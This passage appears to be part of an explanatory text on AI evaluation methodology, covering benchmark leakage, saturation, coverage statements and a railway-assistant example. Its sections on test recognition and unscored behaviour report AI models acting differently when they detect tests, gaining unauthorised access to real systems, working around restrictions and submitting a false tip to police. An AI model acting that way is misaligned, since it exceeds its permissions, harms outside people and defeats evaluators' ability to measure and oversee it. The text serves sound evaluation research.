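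Tasks closer to real use can also change which model looks best. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tests agents on tasks drawn from people's real work at the command line. Its scores correlated at only 0.20 with scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of challenges that experts selected. The Terminal-Bench scores were the officially reported ones, so differences in how the agents ran may explain part of the disagreement.

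### Turning failures into test cases

A trial also reveals failures that nobody expected. Suppose a passenger asks how much "the same as last time" would cost, and the assistant gives the price of a single ticket although the last booking was a return. To turn this into a test case, the company replaces the personal details, recreates the booking record and asks a member of staff to write the correct response. It then adds a matched version in which the last booking was a single.

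The company should report these items separately because, like the adversarial datasets that Bowman and Dahl criticise, they are hardest for the assistant they came from. It also needs to read a random sample of conversations, because a passenger who is given the wrong refund rule may never find out and complain.

### Items that leak

Once developers train the assistant on a test case, a correct response to it may be no more than a memory. If a share m of the items has leaked in this way, and the system gets all of those right, its expected score is

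m + (1 − m)a,

where a is its success rate on new items of the same kind. A system that would get 60% of new items right scores 72% if 30% of the old ones have leaked.

In *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, Abram (2026) points out that test items can also leak through retrieval. An agent that can search the web may find the answer during the test, even if its training ended before anyone wrote the question. Removing the original page may not be enough, because the answer can survive in forum posts, slides or transcripts of talks.

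SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, shows signs of leakage through training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected whether a model had seen its software projects in training, rather than the model's general coding ability.

An evaluator can look for leakage by comparing scores on old and newly written items. Abram warns that items from different months may also differ in difficulty, so a gap in scores doesn't prove leakage. Evaluators can also generate problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. The railway company can have a program pick a new ticket type, departure time and fee for every run and calculate the correct refund. An assistant can't memorise those answers, though it could still learn the pattern of the questions.

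### Scores that reach the ceiling

A dataset can also stop being useful because every leading system does equally well on it. Akhtar and colleagues call this saturation and measured it on 60 text benchmarks. If s₁ is the score of the best model and s₅ that of the fifth-best, they calculate

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The result is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to separate. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which the team classes as high saturation.

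That count depends heavily on how the team calculated the standard error. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, the team treated a benchmark with n items as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93% on 10,000 items. The adjusted standard error is 3.4 points, and saturation is 0.70. The ordinary standard error is 0.34 points, which makes the two models easy to tell apart and saturation almost zero. When the team switched to the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18% of them kept their original saturation category, out of five.

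Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out some benefit. Secrecy is still worthwhile to protect against leakage, but it can't and shouldn't stop models from reaching the ceiling by getting better at the task.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be below 100%. OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Someone should read the remaining failures before deciding that a plateau in scores reflects the limits of the models.

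If all the railway company's candidates get 99% of the clear questions right, those questions can still catch a faulty update, but they won't help the company choose between the candidates. For that, it needs harder questions or questions from a different cell of the audit table.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, in extreme scenarios, such as ones where it might attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic reported that the model often said it was being tested, in a passage of the system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The test had many variants of just three scenarios, and Anthropic expected that the model also recognised them at times when it didn't say so. The company withheld the full results because it didn't trust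 them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

More variants of the same scenarios wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the real situations that a test imitates, but recognises 90% of the test items and always behaves well on those. Its expected failure rate in the test is

(1 − 0.9) × 10% = 1%.

The estimate will be near 1% with 300 items and even nearer with 30,000, but 1% is the wrong number, and adding items only narrows the confidence interval around it.

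A better approach is a matched set in which the task stays the same and only the signs of a test change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put the models online. Anthropic later made a comparison of this kind by editing one transcript to add stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged that real harm was more likely, but still attacked.

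In that case, believing in a simulation did not fully explain the behaviour. One transcript can't show how often recognising a test changes what a model does. The railway company could measure the rate by writing each of 200 requests in two versions. One version would have obvious signs of a test, such as a passenger named "Test User", and the other would be modelled on real messages. If the assistant behaves the same way in both, the company has ruled out a large effect from those signs, though the assistant may respond to others.

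### Behaviour that no rule scores

A test can also lead to important behaviour that its scoring rule doesn't measure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

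According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one task required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. A rule that checked only whether the model had completed an example task would have counted the false tip as a success.

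The same gap can arise in security tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A metric that counted only retrieved data would miss those actions. If the railway assistant can change bookings, its tests should also check for changes the passenger didn't request.

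### What usage logs leave out

Real conversations can't replace constructed test cases. If one conversation in 50,000 includes a serious attack, a random sample of 1,000 has a 2% chance of containing one. Conversations from a month without a strike include no questions from passengers stranded by one. If the assistant can't issue refunds yet, nobody has tried to trick it into issuing one, but people will try once it can. Passengers may also stop asking questions that the assistant answers badly, which makes those questions look rare.

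Researchers sometimes remove the most useful cases when they clean a log. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations after excluding those tagged as adversarial, explicit or too ambiguous to classify. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary use, but a company that copied the procedure would find few attacks and might conclude that it didn't need to test for them.

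Searching a whole log can find events that a sample would miss, provided the search covers the right records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, and found no others as severe, though even a search that large can find only what has already happened.

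### Reporting what the test covered

The company can now write a coverage statement for the version of the assistant it tested, with the filters that passengers will encounter.

| What the company tested | Result | Claim that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations that depend on an early detail | 97 right | It uses early details at least 90% of the time |
| 200 reworded questions | 191 right | None yet: the true rate could be as low as 92%, and the target is 95% |
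| 100 ambiguous questions, each with a clear version | 81 ambiguous and 94 clear handled correctly | It usually asks or covers both readings when needed |
| 88 underspecified questions | 53 handled correctly | It often fails to ask for missing details |
| 10 testers, one day each | No forbidden promise | A similar tester has less than a 26% chance of success |
| Ambiguous questions that depend on an earlier message, 4% of trial use | Not measured | None |
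| Questions during a strike | Not measured | None |

The statement should also give the date of the last comparison with real use and name anyone outside the company who has seen the items.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for describing evaluations. The form's 27 questions fall under five headings: context (who made the evaluation, when and why), scope (what it measures), structure (its data), method (how it scores responses) and alignment (whether the results are reliable and valid). The alignment questions include known limitations and the risk of leakage.

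A standard form makes evaluations easier to compare. Two builders may both say their benchmarks measure reasoning but define it in incompatible ways, and a buyer can notice this more easily if both answer the same questions. A form also prompts builders to disclose details they might otherwise forget, such as which model acted as judge. One factsheet can serve every report that uses the evaluation.

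However, a completed form can still repeat a weak claim. Bordes and colleagues filled in three example factsheets themselves, including one for MT-Bench that lists tracking context over several turns among the abilities tested. The benchmark's 80 questions have only two turns each, and Laban and colleagues classify work built on it as episodic rather than dependent. Bordes and colleagues also call MT-Bench a continuously updated arena, apparently confusing its fixed questions with Chatbot Arena, a related website where people vote on responses.

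The three examples show that the form can describe different kinds of evaluation, but not that it helps readers make better decisions. Bordes and colleagues made some questions optional because long forms take time. The railway company could use the form for the general description and attach its own table of cells and counts. A supplier that lists "multi-turn conversations" under scope would then have to state that only 14 of its 140 conversations depend on an earlier message.
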